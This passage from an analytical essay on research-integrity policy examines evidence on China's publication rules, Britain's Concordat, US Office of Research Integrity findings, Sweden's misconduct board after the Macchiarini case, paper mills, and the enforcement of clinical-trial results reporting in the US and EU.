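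Nobody seems to have done this yet, and it would take a lot of work. If 2% of relevant Swedish papers contained duplicated images before the reform, the same share as in Britain, researchers would need about 2,300 papers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%, and about 10,800 from each period to detect a fall to 1.5%. Detecting the smaller fall would take more papers in total than Bik and her colleagues inspected in all 40 journals.

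Most of the before-and-after evidence comes from China. Retraction Watch's *20 years of retractions in China* (2017) reports that retractions by researchers based there rose from zero in 1997 to more than 150 in 2016, and that about 75% were due to misconduct. The authorities responded in December 2015 with the "Five No's for Publication", non-binding prohibitions on practices such as having a third party write a paper or supplying fake peer reviewers.

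*The impact of "Five No's for Publication" on academic misconduct* (2023) identified 2,881 papers by Chinese authors that were first published between March 2010 and February 2020 and later retracted for misconduct. It grouped them by publication date, not retraction date. In the first quarter after the policy, there were 56 fewer such papers than expected from the earlier trend. After that, the quarterly number grew by 3.34 more papers each quarter than it had before the policy.

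At that rate, the growth would cancel out the initial fall in about 17 quarters (55.8 ÷ 3.34), almost exactly as long as the study followed the policy. By early 2020, China was roughly back where the old trend would have taken it. The real rebound may have been faster, because journals had less time to find problems in the most recent papers.

The initial fall is also suspiciously quick. A drop of 56 is large when the average over the decade was about 72 such papers per quarter. Most papers that came out between December 2015 and February 2016 must have been written and submitted before the policy existed, so researchers could hardly have changed their conduct in time. Journals could have tightened their checks, however, and fake peer review was a well-known problem by then. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) reports that retractions at the publisher SAGE surged around 2015 after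 it emerged that people had manipulated peer review.

By contrast, *Evaluation of research integrity policy* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2024) studied retractions in China's 31 provinces from 2013 to 2022 and estimated that integrity policies increased the number by about 10.8. The increase was about 15.2 in central and western China, and there was no significant effect in the east and northeast. Yao and colleagues treated the extra retractions as a sign that the policies were working, whereas the Five No's study treated a fall as a sign of success. Both readings are defensible, because a policy can lead to retractions of old papers while deterring new fraud. But if a rise and a fall can both count as success, retraction counts cannot show that a policy failed.

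### The 2020 limits on cash rewards

In February 2020, China's science and education ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for publishing in journals. They also told institutions not to hire or promote researchers based solely on their number of papers or citations (Nature Index, *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers*, 2020). If cash rewards cause misconduct, this reform should have reduced it.

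The rewards may not have changed much. Shu, Liu and Larivière (2022), in *China’s Research Evaluation Reform*, found that the ministries had left the details to the provinces. Sixteen of the 31 provinces issued their own documents, which mostly repeated the ministries' statements, and the rest forwarded the originals. The ban covered only direct cash payments for individual papers, so some universities gave each paper a score instead and converted the scores into salary at the end of the year. For researchers at those universities, G would have stayed about the same. Shu told Times Higher Education (*China’s promised research reform ‘little more than PR exercise’*, 2022) that senior administrators owed their promotions to publication counts and rankings, which gave them little reason to push for change.

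Chinese scholars published a record 590,649 indexed papers in 2020, which Shu and colleagues took as a sign that the reform had not yet had an effect. Li Tang, who studies science policy at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Times Higher Education that the reform was meant more to curb abuse of the numbers than to discourage international publishing. If she is right, the number of papers is weak evidence of whether the reform worked. It also doesn't measure how many of the papers were honest.

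Later evidence on conduct is alarming but hard to interpret. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, a 2025 paper on research into a type of stroke, cites a survey, published in 2024, of trainee doctors at 17 hospitals in southwest China. In it, 53.7% admitted at least one form of misconduct, and 49.0% admitted an offense that included falsifying references as well as data. Because of that broad definition, the second figure cannot be compared with the Dutch estimate of 8.3% for fabrication or falsification. No earlier survey covered the same kind of doctors, so it is also unclear whether conduct had improved since 2020.

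Retraction counts are even less helpful for these years because of one publisher, Hindawi. After Wiley bought it, Hindawi retracted so many papers in 2022 and 2023 that its rate reached 320 per 10,000 publications, compared with 4 at Elsevier. The 2025 paper on animal studies cites a report that about 8,200 of 9,600 retracted Hindawi articles had at least one co-author with a Chinese affiliation. A graph of Chinese retractions before and after 2020 would therefore mostly reflect the timing of Hindawi's retractions.

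The government has since turned to detection and punishment. In January 2024, Caixin's *China Tells Colleges to Look Into Retractions of Academic Papers* reported that the education ministry had told universities to investigate their researchers' retracted papers and punish misconduct severely. Researchers who failed to declare a retraction would also be punished, according to UKSG's *China conducts first nationwide review of retractions and research misconduct*. These measures should raise both p and S for researchers who have committed misconduct. They may also make honest researchers slower to retract a mistaken paper, since a retraction now brings an investigation.

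Screening papers for duplicated images would better show whether either reform changed conduct. Researchers could use one fixed method to screen Chinese papers from before and after 2020, and separate the universities that abolished bonuses from those that turned them into points. If money was driving the fraud, duplications should have fallen most at low-ranked universities that stopped paying bonuses.

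## Universities and oversight bodies that investigate misconduct

China's education ministry told universities to investigate their own researchers' retracted papers. In many countries the employer is likewise the first to investigate, and often the only one. These employers face the same conflict of interest that Resnik and Master described in American universities.

The model of rule-breaking applies to universities too. Suppose a finding of misconduct would do a university harm L, an exposed cover-up would do it harm C, and a cover-up has probability q of being exposed. A university that cared only about these harms would bury the case when L > q × C. If C were five times L, it would bury any case with less than a 20% chance of coming out. Real universities employ plenty of people who want to know the truth, and some will confirm a case whatever the consequences. But L is largest for the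 researchers who bring in the most grants and prestige, so universities are probably least reliable when they investigate these researchers.

### Britain's Concordat

The UK's national integrity code is the Concordat to Support Research Integrity. Universities UK, which represents the universities, developed it in 2012, and its eight formal signatories included the public research funders and the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity. They made five commitments: to maintain high standards of rigor and integrity, to follow ethical and legal obligations, to support a culture of integrity, to handle allegations transparently and fairly, and to review progress openly. According to *Research integrity*, a 2018 report by the House of Commons science committee, Universities UK preferred this approach to more regulation because it did not want integrity to become "an issue of compliance".

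The Concordat recommends that universities publish an annual statement, which should cover what they are doing about integrity and how many misconduct investigations they have held. This is a checkable rule, meaning that an outsider can establish a breach from public records, whereas outsiders cannot easily tell whether a university has a culture of integrity. From 2013, public funders also made compliance with the Concordat a condition of research funding. This was an outside sanction, a penalty from someone other than the organization that made the promise.

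In November 2017 the committee wrote to all 136 members of Universities UK to ask whether they were complying. Nearly all could name a person responsible for integrity and a contact for whistleblowers, but fewer had published the annual statement. The Boar (2018), a student newspaper, reported that 58% had published one, 17% intended to do so soon and 25% had not. Chemistry World's *Call for quicker progress on research integrity at UK universities* reported that Universities UK's own figure for institutions with at least one statement was 54%, and that all the most research-intensive universities were complying with the key recommendations.

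Most of the universities without a statement told the committee they had nothing to report because they had held no investigations, although many others had published statements saying they had held none. A few worried about confidentiality or their image. The vice-chancellor of Regent's University London admitted he had not heard of the Concordat.

The funders had failed to notice the problem. England's higher education funding council told the committee that the share of its institutions still "working towards" compliance had fallen from 25% in 2013/14 to 1.6% in 2015/16. But these figures covered general compliance with the Concordat, which is so vague that almost any university could claim it. The research councils checked only a selection of institutions each year and could give no overall figure. Neither had ever imposed a meaningful sanction, and both said they preferred incentives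 to penalties. So despite the funding condition, S was close to zero for a university that ignored the Concordat.

The committee called for full compliance within a year and for a new national body that could check universities' investigations. The government had rejected an external regulator in 2011. *MPs call for UK to create research misconduct watchdog* (Times Higher Education, 2018) reported that MPs were also concerned that universities were hiding cases and that non-disclosure agreements could let offenders move to another employer and start again.

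### What changed after 2018

The government eventually set up the UK Committee on Research Integrity, which promotes good practice and gathers evidence but does not investigate cases. The committee now also hosts the Concordat, so it is responsible for the code as well as for reporting on how well the code is working. For the committee's *Review of annual statements on research integrity* (2025), the consultancy Research Consulting searched for statements from every higher education institution that took part in the UK's 2021 assessment of research quality.

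| Academic year | Institutions with a statement online | Allegations | Investigations | Upheld in full or in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 72% | 283 | 183 | 58 |
| 2020/21 | 78% | 277 | 154 | 93 |
| 2021/22 | 67% | 197 | 103 | 31 |
| 2022/23 | 78% | 181 | 139 | 103 |
| 2023/24 | 75% | 228 | 105 | 64 |

By April 2026, the share for 2023/24 had risen to 90%, according to the UK Committee on Research Integrity (2026). The consultants had stopped searching in June 2025, almost a year after that academic year ended, so the extra statements were either very late or hard to find. The rise from 58% in 2018 to 90% looks like a real improvement, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2018 figure is based on what universities told Parliament and the later one on what searchers found online for a somewhat different group of institutions.

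The cause of the rise is also unclear. The parliamentary committee reported that its letter alone had prompted some universities to act. Funders took more interest in the subject after 2018, a standard template appeared in 2022 (65% of the 2023/24 statements used it), and the national committee has been counting the statements. In the available record, none of this involved withdrawing funding. Publicity seems to work reasonably well on institutions when a rule is easy to follow and outsiders can see who has broken it.

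The numbers in the statements are much less useful. The share of investigations that upheld an allegation, in full or in part, was 30% in 2021/22 and 74% a year later. British scientists' conduct cannot have changed that much in a year. Some universities count cases that began in an earlier year, some include students, and cases that involve several institutions can appear more than once. The statements also almost never explain what happened to the people found guilty. Of the 234 statements for the last two years, the consultants found only two that described serious consequences in detail.

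In 2023/24, 45% of statements reported no allegations and no investigations. Many came from small institutions that do little research, but about a third of such statements over two years came from institutions in the more research-active groups. Parliament's committee said in 2018 that the number of universities reporting no investigations did not match other evidence, such as rising retractions.

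Bishop (2025), in *Review of annual statements on research integrity from U.K. institutions in 2023–2024*, compared the statements with comments made in 2023 on PubPeer, a website where anyone can raise concerns about a published paper. The 117 statements with usable data listed only 25 allegations of fabrication or falsification, at 13 universities. On PubPeer, 49 comments on papers with a lead author in the UK described fabricated or falsified data, mostly manipulated images, and another 28 pointed to signs of a paper mill. Nine universities had more than one PubPeer entry that suggested fabrication or falsification. At four of them, the entries involved senior researchers with several problematic papers, and none of these four had upheld an allegation.

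Some of the accusations on PubPeer will be wrong, and a university may have been investigating quietly when Bishop looked. Still, a university that investigates itself has the most reason to protect people like these four senior researchers, and Lacetera and Zirulia's model predicted that star researchers would be less likely to be caught.

The surveys suggest that 25 allegations is a small number too. The Norwegian survey recorded 31 admissions of fabrication or falsification over three years among 7,291 people. If British universities had 100,000 researchers who behaved the same way, about 140 would offend each year, nearly six times the number of allegations. The Dutch estimate of 8.3% over three years would imply about 2,800 a year. On these assumptions, roughly 1% to 18% of cases lead to a formal allegation, and universities uphold only some of those.

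The UK Committee on Research Integrity has been more positive. It described research integrity in the UK as strong, with no room for complacency (2024), and in *Research Integrity in the UK* (2025) it called the system rigorous and trustworthy. The committee's evidence included a list of highly cited researchers from the data company Clarivate, which removes candidates over integrity concerns such as excessive self-citation. In 2024, Clarivate removed 5.2% of British candidates, against a median of 14.8% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The committee conceded that these rates were too unreliable for firm conclusions.

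The same 2025 statement notes that there is limited data on whether policies and training are effective, and that universities still rarely assess the impact of their integrity work. When they evaluate training, they mostly count attendance and ask whether people liked it. The Concordat had been in place for eleven years when Vitae, an organization that supports researchers' careers, ran a survey in 2023. Only 23% of respondents had some understanding of the Concordat, and another 33% knew it existed.

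A refreshed Concordat came out in April 2025, and organizations had until April 2026 to meet its new expectations. The committee also commissioned the research institute RAND Europe to study how universities handle misconduct and what other countries do. The reports were still in preparation in early 2026. The committee's term now runs only to April 2027, and nobody has yet decided what should replace the committee. In the eight years since the parliamentary inquiry, Britain has not given any national body the power to check a university's investigation.

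### Federal review in the United States

The American system does include an outside check, because the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reviews a university's investigation whenever the research had funding from the health agencies it covers. A typical case goes through these steps:

1. Someone makes an allegation, and the university's research integrity officer assesses whether it is specific enough and would count as misconduct under the federal definition.
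2. The university holds an inquiry, a preliminary look at whether the allegation has enough substance to justify a full investigation.
3. If it does, a university committee examines notebooks, data and emails, interviews the people involved and decides whether misconduct occurred and who committed it.
4. The university sends its report to ORI, which opens a case when the completed report arrives.
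5. ORI reviews the evidence. It can make a federal finding of misconduct, make no finding or decline to pursue the case.
6. If there is a finding, the government can bar the researcher from federal funding for some years or require supervision of their work. The researcher can contest this before a judge. ORI publishes the findings, with names.

The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) depends on the university for nearly all its evidence. It can spot a careless investigation, but it will rarely see a case that a university dismissed after a brief first look.

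Few cases reach the last step. The 2024 figures come from the Office of Research Integrity's *Annual Report CY 2024* (2025) and a breakdown by Martin and Merrill (2026), two lawyers at Holland & Knight. The 2025 figures come from the office's *2025 ORI Annual Report* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received | 713 | 446 |
| Cases opened | 117 | 147 |
| Closed administratively | 39 | 50 |
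| Closed after investigation: declined to pursue | 43 | 82 |
| Closed after investigation: no finding | 31 | 43 |
| Closed after investigation: finding of misconduct | 6 | 2 |

ORI made a finding in 7.5% of the investigated cases it closed in 2024 and 1.6% of those it closed in 2025. In its summary of 2025, ORI stressed that it had closed more cases than the year before, but the extra closures were mostly cases it declined to pursue. It manages more than 6,000 institutional assurance records, so two findings a year is roughly one for every 3,000 institutions.

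The Scientist's *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025* also notes low totals in earlier years. There were three in 2021, when a spokesperson blamed pandemic closures and staffing, and seven in 2016, when the director pointed out that findings are only one outcome of the office's work. The drop in 2025 has drawn attention to leadership turnover and staff cuts. Paul Thaler, a lawyer who represents accused researchers, told Defino in *ORI Makes First Misconduct Finding Since October* that staff losses could further slow an already lengthy process. A scientist considering fraud probably doesn't follow these statistics, but universities' integrity officers do, and they may put less effort into reports that seem unlikely to lead to a finding.

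A rough calculation shows how little the federal findings deter misconduct. Suppose the agencies supported 100,000 researchers and one in 200 fabricated or falsified something each year. With 500 offenders and six findings, the annual chance of a federal finding would be 1.2%. A researcher with no moral qualms would be deterred only if the penalty were more than 80 times the gain. The real risk of punishment is higher, because a university can dismiss a researcher over a case that ORI declines to pursue, and colleagues and journals can ruin a reputation without any official finding.

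The public cannot see how often universities impose such penalties. *Long-Awaited Changes to Research Misconduct Rules Have Arrived*, a law firm's guide to the revised federal rule, notes that the government dropped a proposal to let ORI publish information about institutions' final actions in cases without a federal finding. The proposal would have made American universities' records easier to check, somewhat like the British statements but with details of actual cases. The rule does let institutions disclose allegations before a finding, which Thaler considers especially harmful to the accused.

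The revised rule also gives universities 90 days instead of 60 for an inquiry, and 180 instead of 120 for an investigation. It covers only allegations that institutions receive from January 2026, so a case that used the full time would not have reached ORI until the autumn. The new rule is therefore unlikely to explain any change in the number of findings in 2026.

### How the Macchiarini case changed Swedish law

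Sweden used to rely on its universities to investigate misconduct, as Britain does. It changed its system because of Paolo Macchiarini, an Italian surgeon whom the Karolinska Institute, the country's leading medical university, had recruited in 2010. In 2011 and 2012 he gave three patients at the Karolinska University Hospital plastic windpipes seeded with their own stem cells. His papers described the method as promising, but all three patients eventually died.

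In 2014 four doctors at the hospital reported Macchiarini after finding that the patients' records did not match the claims in his papers. The institute asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor from Uppsala University, to investigate, and in May 2015 he concluded that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. That August the institute's vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten, overruled Gerdin and cleared Macchiarini. In January 2016 Swedish public television broadcast *The Experiments*, a documentary series about the operations. Hamsten resigned within weeks, and the institute dismissed Macchiarini in March.

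In terms of the earlier model, L was very large because the institute had staked its reputation on a celebrated surgeon. The chance of exposure must have looked small until the cameras arrived. An outsider examined the evidence and reached the right conclusion, but the head of the institute was then free to reject it. Neither a code requiring universities to investigate fairly nor better training for investigators would have helped much.

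In 2018, under a new vice-chancellor, the institute reversed its decision and found Macchiarini and six other researchers guilty of misconduct. One of the six, found guilty as a co-author, was among the four doctors who had reported Macchiarini. Whatever its merits, that finding cannot have encouraged other junior colleagues to report misconduct, and most cases begin with someone reporting it. In 2023, a court of appeal sentenced Macchiarini to two and a half years in prison for gross assault.

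Since January 2020, a Swedish law has required universities to refer suspected fabrication, falsification and plagiarism to a national board. A judge chairs the board, and the other members are researchers. It decides whether the person acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and either side can appeal to a court. Universities no longer decide guilt in these cases, but they still choose the penalty and handle lesser breaches.

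Under the board, a vice-chancellor can no longer overrule an investigator, which is the step at which the Macchiarini case went wrong. Whether the board has reduced fraud is unknown, for the reasons that apply to all comparisons of national rules. It still relies on universities to pass cases on, and a department head can still persuade a doctoral student not to complain. Universities are also sometimes right to clear people, as the appeals panel's decision in the Imanishi-Kari case suggests.

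### What university codes leave out

Investigators can only enforce what a code contains. In *Responsible research practices could be more strongly endorsed by Australian university codes* (2023), Ong, Double and colleagues checked the codes of 25 Australian universities active in health and medical research. They asked 19 questions about each code and its linked documents. Three were about definitions, two about ethics approval, nine about good practices that a code might encourage, and five about bad practices that it might discourage. Two people checked each document and counted a practice as covered even if the code only referred readers to the national Australian code.

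The median university covered 10 of the 19. The pattern of gaps is more interesting than the total:

| Item | Codes that covered it, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Ethics approval for human and animal research | 25 |
| Declaring conflicts of interest | 25 |
| Training researchers in integrity | 24 |
| Discouraging fabrication of data | 20 |
| Discouraging selective reporting of results | 18 |
| Making study data public | 18 |
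| Registering an analysis plan in advance | 1 |
| Making analysis code public | 0 |
| Discouraging repeated analysis until a result is significant | 0 |
| Discouraging hypotheses invented after seeing the results | 0 |

The topics that every code covered already had a committee or a form. The practices that no code covered are among the most common ways of making a weak result look strong. In the Oslo survey, new doctoral candidates were least sure about the rule against trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Australian researchers would have found nothing about this in their university's code.

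Ong and colleagues measured the contents of codes rather than researchers' behavior, and a longer code need not produce better science. The 2022 meta-analysis found that training on guidelines mostly improved people's knowledge of them. But a university will struggle to discipline someone for a practice that its code never mentions. The audit also found documents that the public could not open, and one university had to send its ethics manual on request.

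Some institutions have no research integrity system to audit. In *Research integrity guidelines in the academic environment*, Stavale, Pupovac and colleagues (2022) studied ten Brazilian universities whose researchers had retracted papers in the health and life sciences. They report that about 30% had no integrity office or public guidelines, though their own list shows four out of ten. Those four had 11 retractions in total, compared with 103 at the four universities that had an integrity office.

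These counts don't show that integrity offices cause retractions. The University of São Paulo had 46 retractions, but it is Brazil's largest research university. An office may also have opened because of earlier scandals, or it may have helped uncover bad papers. The team found no disciplinary action against authors at the institutions with the most retractions, even authors involved in misconduct several times. An office without sanctions slightly raises the chance of being caught (p) but doesn't change the severity of punishment (S).

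### Had the guilty been trained?

If courses prevented misconduct, few of those found guilty should have taken one. Kalichman (2020) examined this in *Survey study of research integrity officers' perceptions of research practices*. He wrote to the integrity officers, who run investigations, at the 62 members of the Association of American Universities, a group of leading research universities, and asked about their most recent case that ended in a finding of misconduct. Twenty-four gave usable answers.

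Of the 14 officers who knew whether the guilty researcher had taken an integrity course in person, nine said yes, as did six of the 12 who knew about online courses. Kalichman concluded that nobody should put too much faith in training to prevent misconduct, which fits the weak results from trials.

His figures cannot establish that, however, because there was no comparison group. If 80% of all researchers at these universities had taken a course in person, the odds of misconduct would be less than half as high for trained researchers as for untrained ones. If only 50% had taken one, the odds would be 1.8 times as high for trained researchers. The margin of error is also large, since nine out of 14 cases is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 87%.

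Nine officers did not remember whether the person had attended a course, and 11 did not remember whether the person had taken one online, although most could answer questions about how the laboratory kept its records. Universities require these courses partly to prevent misconduct, but when misconduct occurs, they apparently often don't check whether the offender took one.

Kalichman also asked about ten good practices in the laboratories where the misconduct happened.

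| The research group... | Officers who agreed |
|---|---|
| was open about its work with one another | 4 of 21 |
| felt able to speak up about problems | 4 of 17 |
| had a leader who managed people well | 5 of 21 |
| managed its data well | 6 of 21 |
| kept records good enough to reconstruct the work | 9 of 22 |

Two thirds of the officers rated the group's practices as worse than those of groups without misconduct. Hindsight may explain some of this, because an officer who has just spent months on a case will probably judge the laboratory more harshly. Kalichman did not claim that poor practice caused the misconduct. One officer described a fabricator with "no moral compass", whom better record-keeping might not have stopped. Another blamed careless management by the leader of a large group, who could not produce proper records when asked.

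Even so, good records and open discussion would plausibly make misconduct more likely to be detected inside the laboratory, where detection matters most, without involving an investigator. Universities could check some of this in advance, for instance by sampling notebooks. They check course attendance instead, perhaps because it is easier.

### Paper mills

All these arrangements assume that misconduct is committed by a researcher whose employer can investigate it, an assumption that does not fit paper mills. In a 2025 *PNAS* study, Reese Richardson and colleagues at Northwestern University and elsewhere examined how this trade is organized.

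*PLoS ONE* names the editor who handled each paper. Most editors had accepted few papers that the journal later retracted, but a group of 45 had accepted far more than chance would explain. These editors handled about 1.3% of the journal's papers but about 30% of the retracted ones, and more than half had themselves written papers that the journal retracted. Some authors and editors repeatedly handled each other's submissions.

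The team also followed a broker in India that advertised publication in a list of journals. When indexing databases dropped a journal, it tended to disappear from the broker's list and others replaced it. In a third analysis, the team found groups of papers that shared images, often from the same publisher and within a short period, as if a single producer had made them from a common stock.

The team also estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles had been doubling about every 1.5 years, while the total number of scientific articles had been doubling about every 15 years. At those rates, after six years there would be 16 times as many suspected mill articles but only about 1.3 times as many articles overall. Volunteers compile the lists of suspected articles by looking for known signs of mills, so the trend depends partly on where they look and which signs they recognize.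 It could also be an underestimate, because the lists miss mills that avoid those signs.

Integrity codes have almost no influence on paper mills. A mill's owner has no university post to lose and has not promised anyone to be honest, so N is missing for the seller, and S is usually missing too unless a country prosecutes. The customers do have employers, and some are caught. One of the British annual statements describes a student, apparently a doctoral candidate, whose paper-mill activity led to retractions and who withdrew before graduating. But if a mill has 200 customers at 200 universities, each university has only one suspicious paper to investigate, which may look like one person's lapse or even an honest mistake.

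The evidence linking those papers is in publishers' submission systems and the published literature. Only someone who compares papers across institutions can see that an image in a paper from one hospital also appears in papers from nine others. Hindawi retracted thousands of papers because its new owner looked at its journals as a whole, not because universities investigated individual employees. Dishonest editors are even harder for universities to catch, because a university has no reason to review the papers its professors accept for journals.

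Bishop recommends that universities not handle serious allegations alone and that investigators use PubPeer proactively. Both would help with paper mills. A national board like Sweden's could notice when several universities report similar papers, although it would see only the mills' customers in its own country.

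## Trial registration, reporting deadlines and journal checklists

Universities struggle to judge misconduct partly because they have to find out what someone did in private and whether they meant it. Checkable rules, such as a deadline for posting a trial's results, avoid this difficulty. Most of the evidence on such rules comes from medicine, where rule-makers range from the US Congress to the editors of a single journal.

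### Registering trials before they start

A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and side effects. The primary outcome is the one researchers name in advance as the main test of the treatment. If they choose it after seeing the results, they can pick whichever outcome looks best. A trial of a useless drug that tracks 20 unrelated outcomes has about a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit on at least one of them.

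Trial registration lets anyone compare a paper with the researchers' original plan. Researchers post the plan, including the primary outcome, on a public site such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government runs. Since 2005, the member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have required registration before the first participant enrolls, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* Editors check compliance, and the journals will not publish trials that break the rule. Researchers who miss the deadline cannot comply later, because participants have already enrolled.

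*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that declaring outcomes changes what trials report. It covers 55 large trials of drugs or supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, while all 25 later ones had. A significant benefit on the primary outcome was found in 17 (57%) of the earlier trials and 2 (8%) of the later ones.

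Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall.

| Rival explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Later trials compared drugs with effective older treatments instead of a placebo | 60% of earlier trials and 64% of later ones used a placebo |
| Drug companies had less influence on later trials | 23 of the 25 later trials had company money or donated drugs |
| Researchers stopped hiding disappointing trials | Researchers had published nearly all trials of this size anyway |
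| Researchers ran later trials more precisely | Greater precision should make real benefits easier to detect |

Their most persuasive evidence is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome showed a significant benefit. If the researchers had been free to make that measure the primary outcome, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, close to the 57% for the earlier trials.

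The earlier trials may have shown more benefits partly because they chose easier targets. More than half of them had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, compared with four of the later ones. But among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the share with a benefit also fell, from about 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

The choice of treatments may explain more. Approvals of new heart drugs had been declining since about 1998. At least nine of the later trials tested hormones, vitamins or other supplements, and none of the nine found a benefit, perhaps because these treatments do not prevent heart disease. The registered trials in this sample are also exactly the later ones, so nobody can separate the effect of registering from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

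The fall in positive results began before journals threatened to reject unregistered trials, so it is hard to credit the journals in particular. Thirteen of the 25 registered trials came out before the editors' rule took effect in 2005, and only one of the 13 found a benefit. The results still support the idea that declaring an outcome in public restrains researchers. But registration does not prevent all outcome switching, since investigators have found selective reporting among registered trials too.

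### An American deadline with fines

Registration records what researchers planned, but it does not ensure that they report their results. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of many trials, meaning the organizations in charge of them, to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. Officials took until 2016 to publish a regulation clarifying which trials the law covered, and the first results under that regulation were due in January 2018. The FDA, which regulates medicines, can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial, so on paper this rule is much stronger than any integrity code.

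DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked whether sponsors reported trial results as the law requires. They examined the 4,209 trials in the registry whose results were due by September 2019, excluding trials whose status was unclear. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them on time (40.9%) and 964 late, and had not reported results for the other 1,523. The share reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

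At the 2019 rate, the fine for a single trial that was a year late would have been about $4.4 million. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the government could have collected more than $4 billion in total, but they found no record of any fine. When asked about this, an FDA analyst replied that the agency aimed for "voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action". In the model of rule-breaking, the penalty, S, was very large, but the chance of having to pay it was close to zero.

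The law had some effect. Sponsors submitted far more results as the deadline approached, and the median trial reported 424 days after completion, only 59 days late. Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and the sponsors with the most trials had about 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31.4%.

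These differences suggest that many sponsors broke the law through disorganization rather than to hide a bad result. A large drug company employs people to file results, but a professor with one small trial may not know about the deadline, or may have moved to another university before it arrives. If so, a reminder might work almost as well as a fine for some sponsors, which is roughly the FDA's position.

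The FDA has since tried reminders on a larger scale. In March 2026 it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers after finding that 29.6% of the trials it thought the law very likely covered had no results (BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*). That is lower than the 36% in the 2019 study, but the improvement may not be real because, according to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA did not disclose which years it had examined.

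Stronger measures remain rare. The FDA first sends a pre-notice, a letter that gives the sponsor a chance to correct the problem, and may follow it with a formal notice of noncompliance. In April 2026 Columbia Gorge News reported that the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, and that none had led to a fine. At about 18 pre-notices a year, spread evenly over 2,200 delinquent sponsors, each sponsor would have less than a 1% chance per year of receiving one.

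*FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports that the FDA sent two more formal notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines had petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices and start imposing fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused the request on fines, citing its discretion. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page still listed no penalties in July 2026.

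Delays persist even for approved drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) cataloged 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took more than a year to post on average. The sponsors have often dealt with the FDA for years and presumably know the rules well.

### Naming sponsors in Europe

The European Commission set a simpler rule in a 2012 guideline, which required sponsors to post results on the EU's trial register within 12 months of a trial's end. The rule covered nearly all drug trials registered since 2004, except most of the earliest safety trials, and sponsors had until 21 December 2016 to post overdue results. National governments were responsible for penalties.

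In *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018) found that, as of January 2018, sponsors had reported results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials with results due. Companies had reported 68.1% of their due trials, compared with 11.0% for universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors. The team also launched the EU Trials Tracker, a website that lists each overdue trial and the reporting record of each named sponsor.

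Reporting then rose sharply. By May 2021, 70.2% of due trials had results, according to *European non-commercial sponsors showed substantial variation in results reporting* (Dal-Ré, Goldacre and colleagues, 2022). The change was largest among 49 major non-commercial sponsors, which went from reporting 147 of 983 due trials (15%) to 1,332 of 2,134 (62%). None of the 49 had reported more than 90% of its due trials in 2018, but thirteen had by 2021. CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back* gives a figure of 83.6% for July 2022.

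DeVito and colleagues had predicted that reporting would improve only when regulators routinely imposed fines, although they thought public audits might help in the meantime. In Europe, reporting improved without routine fines. It is less clear that naming sponsors caused this, because European authorities were also acting. In June 2019 the Commission and the medicines regulators issued a joint statement on the missing results. Regulators in several countries also began contacting sponsors, using lists that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) compiled. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that this contact had improved reporting.

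The differences between countries suggest that publicity matters most when someone acts on it. The tracker named both British and French institutions, but by May 2021 the five most active non-commercial sponsors in Britain had reported 94% of their due trials, compared with 4% for the five in France. The public hospitals of Paris had reported one trial. Dal-Ré and colleagues think campaigning and political interest in Britain may explain its lead. The AllTrials campaign, which presses for the publication of all trial results, began there. Reporting by sponsors elsewhere in Europe also rose, from 8% to 43%.

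American evidence supports the same conclusion. The Oxford group behind the European tracker launched one for the United States in 2018, and on-time reporting there stayed flat for the following year. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?* still lists overdue American trials, using data updated to November 2026, and compares the fines the government could have imposed with those it has claimed. American sponsors have therefore been publicly named for eight years, but without the follow-up from national regulators that European sponsors received.

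British universities also behaved very differently on the two registries. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, in October 2020, thirty leading universities had posted no results for 89.6% of their due trials on the American registry. The American law covered only four of those trials, and neither European nor British rules required results on that site. Seven months later, the 14 major non-commercial sponsors in Britain had reported 94% of their due trials on the European register. The two groups of institutions and trials are not identical, but the gap is much too large for that to explain all of it. The universities could report results, and mostly did so where they had a clear duty to and people were watching.

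### What trackers cannot see

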